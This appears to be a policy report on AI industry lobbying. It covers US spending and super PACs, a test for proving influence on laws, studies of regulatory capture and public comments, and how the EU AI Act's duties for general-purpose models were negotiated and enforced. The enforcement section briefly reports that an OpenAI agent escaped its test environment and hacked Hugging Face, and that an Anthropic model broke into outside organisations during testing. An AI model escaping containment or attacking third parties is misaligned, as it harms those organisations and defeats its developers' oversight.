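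Eleven large technology and AI companies and their main trade associations spent a combined $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for political reform. Truthout found that civil rights and AI governance groups typically have lobbying budgets in the low six figures.

The music industry is better funded, so on copyright, at least, developers face opponents who can afford access. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government reported, and the songwriters' and publishers' society ASCAP paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. This fits Ball's expectation that professions and industries threatened by AI would also try to influence its regulation.

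### Trade associations and the trip to Austin

A trade association can ask for things its members would rather not request under their own names. Experts told Wei and colleagues that associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that the largest members could have the most say over an association's positions. An association also makes a request look like the view of a whole industry. One interviewee considered this appearance of consensus the most important channel of influence, because governments often defer to it.

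Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The institute belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include the largest technology companies. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, a member of the Republican whip's staff, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies.

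Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law that would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. The council praised it. The trip shows that companies had the attention of the right people at the right time, but it can hardly have produced a draft of that length in four days. The draft also included a requirement the council had not wanted, that large developers undergo an outside safety audit twice a year. Shaw describes the council's members as lobbying for voluntary safety standards. A fairer test of the trip's influence would compare versions of the draft from before and after it, alongside the briefing papers the companies handed out.

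### Election money in 2026

Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir. An affiliated organisation announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI law. Meta set up two super PACs of its own and pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to one that supports candidates for state office.

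Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the AI industry's methods and many of its campaign staff to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign in Washington. One of the two people who run Leading the Future is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC. Leading the Future has one fund for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can spend in either party's primaries. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's bill on the most advanced AI models, and was running for Congress. The fund for Democrats initially spent $118,350 against him.

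Supporters of regulation raised money too. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a fifth of what Leading the Future had raised before the election year began. The gift is still a large exception to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

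In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), its analysis of the November elections, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups, which had the larger fund, did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well. These results are weak evidence of the money's effect because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which helped or hurt candidates regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Transformer also found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

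Election money may still influence politicians it does not target. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Shortly after the advertisements against Bores began, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act. But companies were also doing more conventional lobbying in the state that year, and Anthropic had registered to lobby there for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Hochul may also have had her own doubts about the bill, so the timing does not show whether the advertisements influenced her.

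### A four-part test of influence

The case that a company changed a law is strong when someone can produce:

1. a dated request from the company for particular wording, or for its removal
2. a draft from before the request that did not contain what the company wanted
3. a later draft that changed in the way the company asked
4. no better explanation for the change

The first three items establish the order of events. A letter written after a change cannot have caused it, and without the earlier draft nobody can tell whether officials had planned the wording all along. The fourth item is the hardest to satisfy because other people may have asked for the same thing, officials may have changed their minds for their own reasons, or negotiators may have traded the clause for something in another article. A company's letter explains much more of a change when nobody else raised the matter and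 the new draft repeats the company's sentence than when ten governments also wanted the duty removed.

The dispute over AI literacy in the EU's Digital Omnibus shows the limits of applying this test with public documents. The Commission's proposal, Estonia's objection with its replacement wording, and the final law are all public. But Parliament or other governments may have wanted the same outcome, so Estonia's comment was perhaps one cause among several. If a company had persuaded Estonian officials to write the comment, the public record would not show that.

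Campaigners often skip part of this work. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory argues that years of pressure on the AI Act produced the result technology companies wanted. By its account, companies lobbied officials directly, worked through covert groups and funded experts, and the US government joined in late. Parliament and the Council then postponed the question of general-purpose AI and narrowed the definition of an AI system. The group obtained documents about these contacts. Such documents can include dated requests, which makes them much better evidence than a count of meetings. But governments had their own reasons to postpone a difficult question, and a narrower definition also appealed to people who feared the Act would cover ordinary software.

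The test also misses some real influence. If a company persuades officials to leave a subject out of the first draft, there is no earlier text to compare. The test also cannot detect the effect of an idea that spreads for years before anyone begins to write a law. A failed test therefore means only that nobody has demonstrated influence. Experts in the most detailed interview study of AI lobbying were worried about influence at these early stages.

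### How policy experts describe regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues studied how industry might capture American policy on general-purpose AI. They define capture as an outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence that passes the four-part test may therefore be harmless, as when a developer points out a technical mistake and officials correct it.

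In January and February 2024 the lead researcher held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The participants were a current and a former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organisations, six from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from European and British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They promised anonymity because most information about lobbying is private and people in policy jobs are reluctant to discuss it openly. Each participant saw a table of possible routes of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

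| Route | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, events and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and steering university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting information |
| Status | 7 | Trading on technical expertise or social prestige |
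| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money and similar benefits |
| Information overload | 1 | Giving officials more material than they can assess |

The experts gave several examples of agenda-setting, which companies can do without asking for specific wording. Companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. They publish their own safety policies, which lawmakers may then treat as the natural starting point for a statute. They also prefer to argue about technical details, where, according to one former congressional staffer, they know more than their opponents and can produce more statistics.

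Most of the interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and developers' requests up to mid-2026 did mostly seek lighter duties. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to limit competition, and one of them thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. Another interviewee suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they could comply at little cost while competitors had to catch up. OpenAI's later list of requests attracted the same suspicion.

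Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against declaring capture while the debate is still going on. Capture is hard to judge partly because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. A law that favours innovation over privacy could look like capture to one expert and a reasonable compromise to another.

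The counts record what experts believed, and the researchers' table may have prompted some of the answers. No one speaking for a developer was interviewed to dispute those answers. The interviews took place before the industry's election funds existed, which may be why only four experts mentioned donations. Still, the ranking is useful because it separates the routes that informed people consider important from those they rarely notice.

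The study also complicates a popular argument against regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the risk of capture as a reason to avoid new AI statutes. A few large companies gain a lot from favourable rules while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else, so the companies will organise and shape the law. The paper would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm. This argument works better against licensing than against new AI rules in general. If the experts in the interviews are right, companies may be lobbying for no new rules, and refusing to legislate would give them what they want.

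Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society groups. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* goes further, drawing on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies to call for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Such rules would address private meetings directly, but officials would still need some way to learn what only developers know.

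### What companies put in written comments

Public comments to federal agencies are the easiest form of lobbying to study. Companies do not always submit the most comments. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models, 326 people and organisations replied. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 241 individuals, 30 firms and nine trade associations among them. They found few signs that officials had used the replies, either there or in similar consultations in Australia and Colombia. Aaronson (2025) notes in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that the US agency asked 52 questions and most people answered only one or two. The agency's final report gave no details of the comments.

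Regulators depend on the facts they receive, so a company could still gain an advantage if its comments contained far more evidence than anyone else's. Scholars use the term "information capture" for cases where a company gains control of a decision by supplying the most material, and the most technical. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether comments on AI fit that description.

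The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 consultations ("dockets") by ten agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a published government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. They removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and near-identical copies from organised campaigns, which left 2,664.

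A language model then extracted the sources that the comments cited. In a test on 101 hand-labelled documents, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of the items it marked were correct. These errors would distort the comparison only if the model were more accurate on one group's comments than on another's. The researchers sorted the commenters into six types and the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

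Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a regression model to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. The model also accounts for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. In the table, businesses are the baseline, with four expected sources. The last column multiplies that number by each group's ratio.

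| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to business | Expected sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gaps between businesses and the other groups are too large to put down to chance. Civil society groups plausibly cited between 1.8 and 3.0 times as many sources as businesses. The four groups that cited the most sources do not differ reliably from one another. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source than businesses did.

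Companies cited less evidence in their comments than any other group except individuals, whereas we would expect them to cite the most if they were overwhelming regulators with evidence. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. They also point out that businesses often call for "evidence-based" policy despite citing so little evidence themselves.

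Businesses submitted the most comments of any group, 709 of 2,664, but cited 748 research works, against 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities. Adding the 443 works that trade associations cited still leaves industry below civil society alone. These totals matter because information capture is about total volume. The comparison holds length constant, so it could miss businesses outweighing everyone else by writing more.

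Trade associations narrow the gap, however, citing legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suspect a division of labour, in which a company writes from experience and its association makes the legal case. Companies' comments alone would therefore understate what industry as a whole supplies.

Tran and colleagues also expected companies to cite their own work more often than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed at the time. The researchers conclude that the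 risk of information capture comes from a small number of organisations that keep submitting their own evidence, whatever their sector.

Counting sources does not measure how useful or persuasive they were. A website might be a technical report from a developer or a short news article. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its longest technical material. A company describing its own product may not need to cite anything. For example, a developer can report without a footnote that it tested a model for dangerous abilities and found none, and an agency may have no means of checking the claim. Nine interviewees named the withholding or selection of information as a problem, while only one named information overload. The comment study is therefore evidence against influence through information overload, the route that experts had already considered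 least important.

The study also does not show which comments worked, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Political scientists have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, while computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what a rule contains.

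Alexander Love (2026), whose results Tran and colleagues report, studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love argues they do to protect the rule in court. A company's name in a final rule is therefore evidence that the agency read its comment, but a changed draft would be much stronger evidence of influence.

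Private access may matter more than any of this. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress, which their data don't cover. A company can submit a comment with little substance and then explain its real concerns to the same officials in a meeting. The comment is a public, dated request, but the public usually learns only the date, names and general subject of a meeting, and often not even that for meetings in Congress.

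## Model makers or model users: who bears the duties under the EU AI Act

For almost three years, the institutions that wrote the EU AI Act disagreed about who should be responsible for a general-purpose model. A developer trains the model, but another firm usually decides what to use it for, and only some of those uses are risky. Lawmakers could put heavy duties on the developer, on the firm with the risky use, or on both, and their choice changed with almost every draft. Journalists and campaigners obtained many of the companies' letters and position papers through freedom of information requests, so what the companies wanted can be compared with each draft.

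### A law about uses

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones and left most others with few obligations. The list, in Annex III, included recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications, evaluating candidates". A company selling a listed system would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before putting the system on the market, the company would also need a "conformity assessment", a check that it met these requirements.

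The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In the hiring example, the software firm would have had all these duties for its CV-ranking tool, and the retailer would have had to follow the firm's instructions. The developer of the language model would have had no duties, even if the tool ranked women lower because of the text the model was trained on.

France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, tried to close this gap. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by trade associations, dates the first French proposal to 13 May. Under the French text of June 2022, a general-purpose system would escape the high-risk rules only if its instructions explicitly excluded every high-risk use and its developer did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Anyone who sells a chatbot to the public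 has such reasons, so the exemption could easily have had no practical effect.

The US government also objected. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes an unofficial paper in which American officials argued that risk-management duties would be very burdensome for all developers of general-purpose systems and "in some cases impossible" to meet. They wrote that the high-risk rules assume a supplier knows who uses its system and in what setting, but that it may not.

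### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the company's first such meeting. According to the Commission's record, quoted in Perrigo's (2023) TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. One Commission source told Perrigo that they had not explained what good regulation would look like. In September, OpenAI answered that question in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials, which the company says policymakers had requested.

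OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It expected to qualify for the French exemption because it already restricted such uses. But it objected to the clause on foreseeable misuse, because a developer that studied how people might misuse its system would then have reason to expect misuse and lose the exemption, while a developer that never looked would keep it. OpenAI wanted to delete the clause and exempt any developer that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The objection was a good one, but the replacement suited OpenAI, because the company said it already did all of this and the word "reasonable" left a lot to the developer's judgment.

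OpenAI also objected to a draft European Parliament report that would have added to the high-risk list any system whose text could falsely appear to be written by a human. It argued that this would cover GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E merely because they could produce such content. It preferred to rely on a separate article that required companies to disclose AI-generated content.

OpenAI also wanted developers to be able to change a high-risk system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment. It gave the example of hate speech filters, which need frequent updates because hate speech changes as new social movements appear. If a safety change turned out to harm people, the developer would withdraw it and go through the assessment.

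OpenAI's last request was to limit the list to systems with a material effect on someone's job or education, and it supplied replacement wording. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and OpenAI feared that officials would treat this as "advertising vacancies". Drafting exam questions might likewise count as "assessing students". In both cases a person reviews the text before anyone uses it.

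OpenAI agreed that a system should be high-risk if an employer relies on it as a primary input to hiring decisions, and did not ask for lighter rules for tools like the CV ranker. It also refused to support the use of GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, so the software firm could not have built its tool on GPT-3.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and kept the clause on foreseeable misuse. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses. The Commission would decide how they applied in an "implementing act", a detailed measure adopted after the law itself. The developer of the general-purpose system behind the hiring tool would have shared some of the software firm's duties, but neither company could have known which ones until the Commission adopted that act.

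Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, an investigation published shortly before the final deal, links this postponement to intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. Some of the industry did not want a postponement. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, called it inappropriate to leave such a central question to the EU's administration. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, thought that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach.

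### Parliament's rules for foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers met and while Parliament was still working on its amendments. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that systems able to write complex text without human oversight should count as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, replied that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI with lobbyists and others that month, the most in any month that Corporate Europe Observatory counted in 2023.

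Parliament then treated models separately from their uses. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an association of advertising lawyers. General-purpose systems would not be high-risk by default, but a new Article 28b would impose duties on developers of "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

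A developer would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved. It would also have to document the model for the firms that build on it. Developers of models that generate content would have further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply even to developers that gave their models away.

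In the hiring example, the developer would have had to check the model for a tendency to discriminate before releasing it, even if the developer did not know about the hiring tool. The software firm would still have had to meet every high-risk requirement, and the retailer would have had to assess the effect on applicants' rights.

A week after the vote, TIME reported that the "final text" included several of OpenAI's proposals. That text was only Parliament's negotiating position, and the law changed again in December, so the table gives two results for each request.

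| What OpenAI asked for | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems, if the developer excludes high-risk uses and acts against misuse | Met, but with separate duties for all foundation models | Met, but with separate duties for all models and heavier ones for the most capable |
| No high-risk status for systems that write text resembling a human's | Met | Met, with a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
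| No new assessment after a change made for safety | Not met | Not met, although changes planned in the first assessment do not require a new one |
| Job and education rules limited to systems with a material effect on people | Largely met | Largely met |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, told Perrigo about the second request. It is less clear whether the request was the reason. OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the clause was in a Parliament draft. The company met members of Parliament seven times in 2023 and may have made the same case to them. However, the two lead members were still proposing something similar in March, six months after the white paper, and dropped it after colleagues such as Voss openly opposed it.

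The evidence on job descriptions is a little stronger. The Commission's list of high-risk uses included "advertising vacancies", while the final law lists placing "targeted job advertisements". The law also lets a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Uber, Spotify and other companies had also complained about the high-risk categories, so OpenAI was one of several companies with this wish. Parliament's own lawyers objected during the trilogue that the exemption gave producers wide room to decide whether the rules applied to them. The CV-ranking tool would not qualify for the exemption, because the final law denies it to any system that profiles people.

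### Who knows the flaws and who knows the use

Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The case for this depends on who has the relevant knowledge. When a retailer uses a hiring tool that a software firm built on a language model, the model's developer does not know the retailer's vacancies, its selection criteria or how carefully its recruiters read the rankings. The developer cannot check whether the retailer is rejecting too many women, so it could only guess how to manage that risk. The software firm designed the tool for hiring and can run the check.

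The software firm has the opposite problem, because it does not know what the developer trained the model on or which flaws the developer found before release. It can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and see whether the women's CVs score lower. If they do, it can remove the names or buy another model, but it can't correct the model for other firms. Five hundred firms that build on the same model would each have to find the fault themselves. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argues for strict rules on models for this reason.

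The claim that developers cannot see how customers use their models is also only partly true. OpenAI wrote in its white paper that selling GPT-3 through a programming interface allowed it to review who signed up, monitor use and stop repeated abuse. It presented this as a reason for lighter rules, but it is also evidence that a developer can take some responsibility for how its model is used. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer see how the model is used, so the American objection is much stronger for Meta or Mistral than for OpenAI.

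These arguments support dividing duties by what each company knows, so that the developer tests the model and shares the results, and the software firm tests the tool. Parliament's text did roughly this. The remaining dispute was over how much a developer should have to do before anyone has found a risky use. Google suggested in early September 2023 that the rules should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". The developer's duties would then begin only when a customer built something like the hiring tool, after the model was already on the market.

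Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's but wanted to remove the independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the trilogue's four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the agreed text.

### Mistral and the three governments

By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing tiered rules. The strictest tier would cover "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood, and would require regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten developers would fall into it. The plan became public on 17 October, but Microsoft had already sent governments a paper dated 13 October asking that the Act cover only the most capable models. The dates support Corporate Europe Observatory's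 conclusion that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it.

France, Germany and Italy were a bigger obstacle. In the trilogue of 10 November they refused binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Under their proposal, developers would have to publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and how it performs, but Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology", as quoted by TechInformed. Microsoft had made much the same argument in March.

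Under this plan, the rules for the hiring tool would have been close to those in the Commission's 2021 draft. The developer would have published a model card and followed a code, while the software firm would have carried all the enforceable duties.

Mistral was the company France most hoped to protect. Its founders, who had worked at Meta and Google, started it in May 2023 and raised €105 million four weeks later, when it had hardly any staff. Cédric O, the former French minister who advised it, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability. Germany similarly hoped to protect Aleph Alpha, whose backers had just put in $500 million.

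Verfassungsblog attributes the governments' stance to pressure from these two companies. But the governments already wanted a European rival to OpenAI, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said publicly that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. Mistral's arguments and French industrial policy supported the same position, so it is unclear from the record how much the lobbying added.

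The three governments did not address a weakness in the argument about small firms. A few small European firms make foundation models, but thousands use them. Suppose a thorough discrimination test costs the developer €500,000. If 1,000 firms build on the model, that is €500 each. If the developer does not test, and each firm spends even €20,000 on a weaker test, the total is €20 million. Verfassungsblog makes the same point without numbers, warning that the plan would move compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to small firms and public agencies.

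Still, many of the companies that signed the open letter used models rather than made them. They had some reason to fear strict rules, because developers could pass on the costs or stay out of Europe, as OpenAI's Sam Altman had briefly threatened to do in May. But exempting every developer was a very broad way to help Mistral, since a size threshold could spare young companies without sparing Google.

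### The December compromise

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They rejected pure self-regulation. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have binding duties, with more for models that pose systemic risk. These became Articles 51 to 55 of the final law:

- **Article 51** defines the models with systemic risk. They have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria such as its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and its number of users.
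- **Article 52** gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.
- **Article 53** applies to all developers. They must keep technical documentation, tell downstream firms what the model can and cannot do, and meet two duties on copyright. Developers of free, open-source models may skip the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.
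- **Article 54** requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- **Article 55** applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

In the hiring example, the developer owes the software firm information about the model but doesn't take on any of the high-risk requirements. The software firm bears those, as in the Commission's first draft. The retailer must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the tool.

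The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are law and carry fines, but they got part of what they wanted. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, open models like those Mistral became known for have lighter duties, and the power to fine developers took effect a year after the duties did.

The large American companies also had mixed results. Microsoft had wanted to remove a requirement for independent experts, and Article 55 does not include one. But Google failed to get rid of the top tier, both companies failed to exempt text chatbots from the transparency rules, and the law kept the summary of training data despite objections from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory had predicted that the talks would end with severely weakened rules for these models, or none. The law does not include the outside audits that negotiators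 had discussed in October, but the duties that remain are binding.

The threshold of 10^25 operations made the compromise possible. In December 2023 the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so it left out the European companies that France and Germany were worried about. Critics of the threshold, including Google in its crash-test comparison, say that computation is a poor measure of danger. The law partly meets this objection, because it uses computation only to decide which developers must test their models for systemic risks under Article 55. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can impose the same duties on models below it.

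But the threshold is a poor guide to harms like biased hiring. A model trained with half as much computation, 5 × 10^24 operations, can rank female job applicants unfairly at thousands of employers, and its developer would have no duty under Article 55 to look for the problem unless the Commission designated the model. The threshold is better suited to dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as cyberattacks. Choosing it therefore also favoured those dangers over discrimination, which is left mostly to downstream firms to address.

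### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into line, according to EUbusiness. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the office's first choice, before it uses these powers.

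OpenAI's public position has changed since its white paper. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, endorses the code of practice but still asks for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the code.

Because the high-risk rules were delayed, the software firm does not have to meet them for its hiring tool until December 2027, but the developer's duty to inform the firm already applies. If the developer doesn't supply the information, the firm can complain through a channel that the AI Office opened in August for companies that build on general-purpose models, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). During the negotiations,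 companies had argued for the reverse, with rules for the application and few or none for the model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the EU authorities, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

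Further requests concerned events during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

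These incidents do not fit the idea that risk lies only in the application. The models did the damage while their developers were testing them, so there was no deployer to hold responsible, and the organisations they attacked had not chosen to use them. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of Parliament, including Benifei, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected at that stage, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. No court has ruled on either reading.

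Benifei also doubts that the AI Office, with about 125 staff, has enough people for the job. The EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and one EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules by early December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

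## Which risks count as systemic: the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it defines the term in a single sentence and leaves the list of risks to the Code of Practice. The list matters to developers because they have to analyse every risk on it before they release a model and may be able to set the others aside. The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025. Large-scale discrimination was on their first list but is missing from the final one, a change Google and Microsoft had asked for.

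### Thirteen experts and about a thousand participants

The EU usually leaves technical detail to standards bodies, but they would have been too slow here, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. The duties on model developers applied just one year after the Act entered into force, so lawmakers chose a code that companies, independent experts and civil society groups would work out together.

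The AI Office appointed thirteen experts to lead four working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical safeguards. A third group dealt with company governance, and a fourth with transparency and copyright.

About 1,000 people took part, but model developers had better access than most. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) confirms that developers had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes a list of the companies invited. Fifteen, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The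 European companies included Mistral and the Finnish firm Silo AI. The list doesn't show whether every company attended.

About 350 other organisations joined large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not speak or write comments during the meetings, but they could send written comments on each draft, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first. The Commission promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this never happened.

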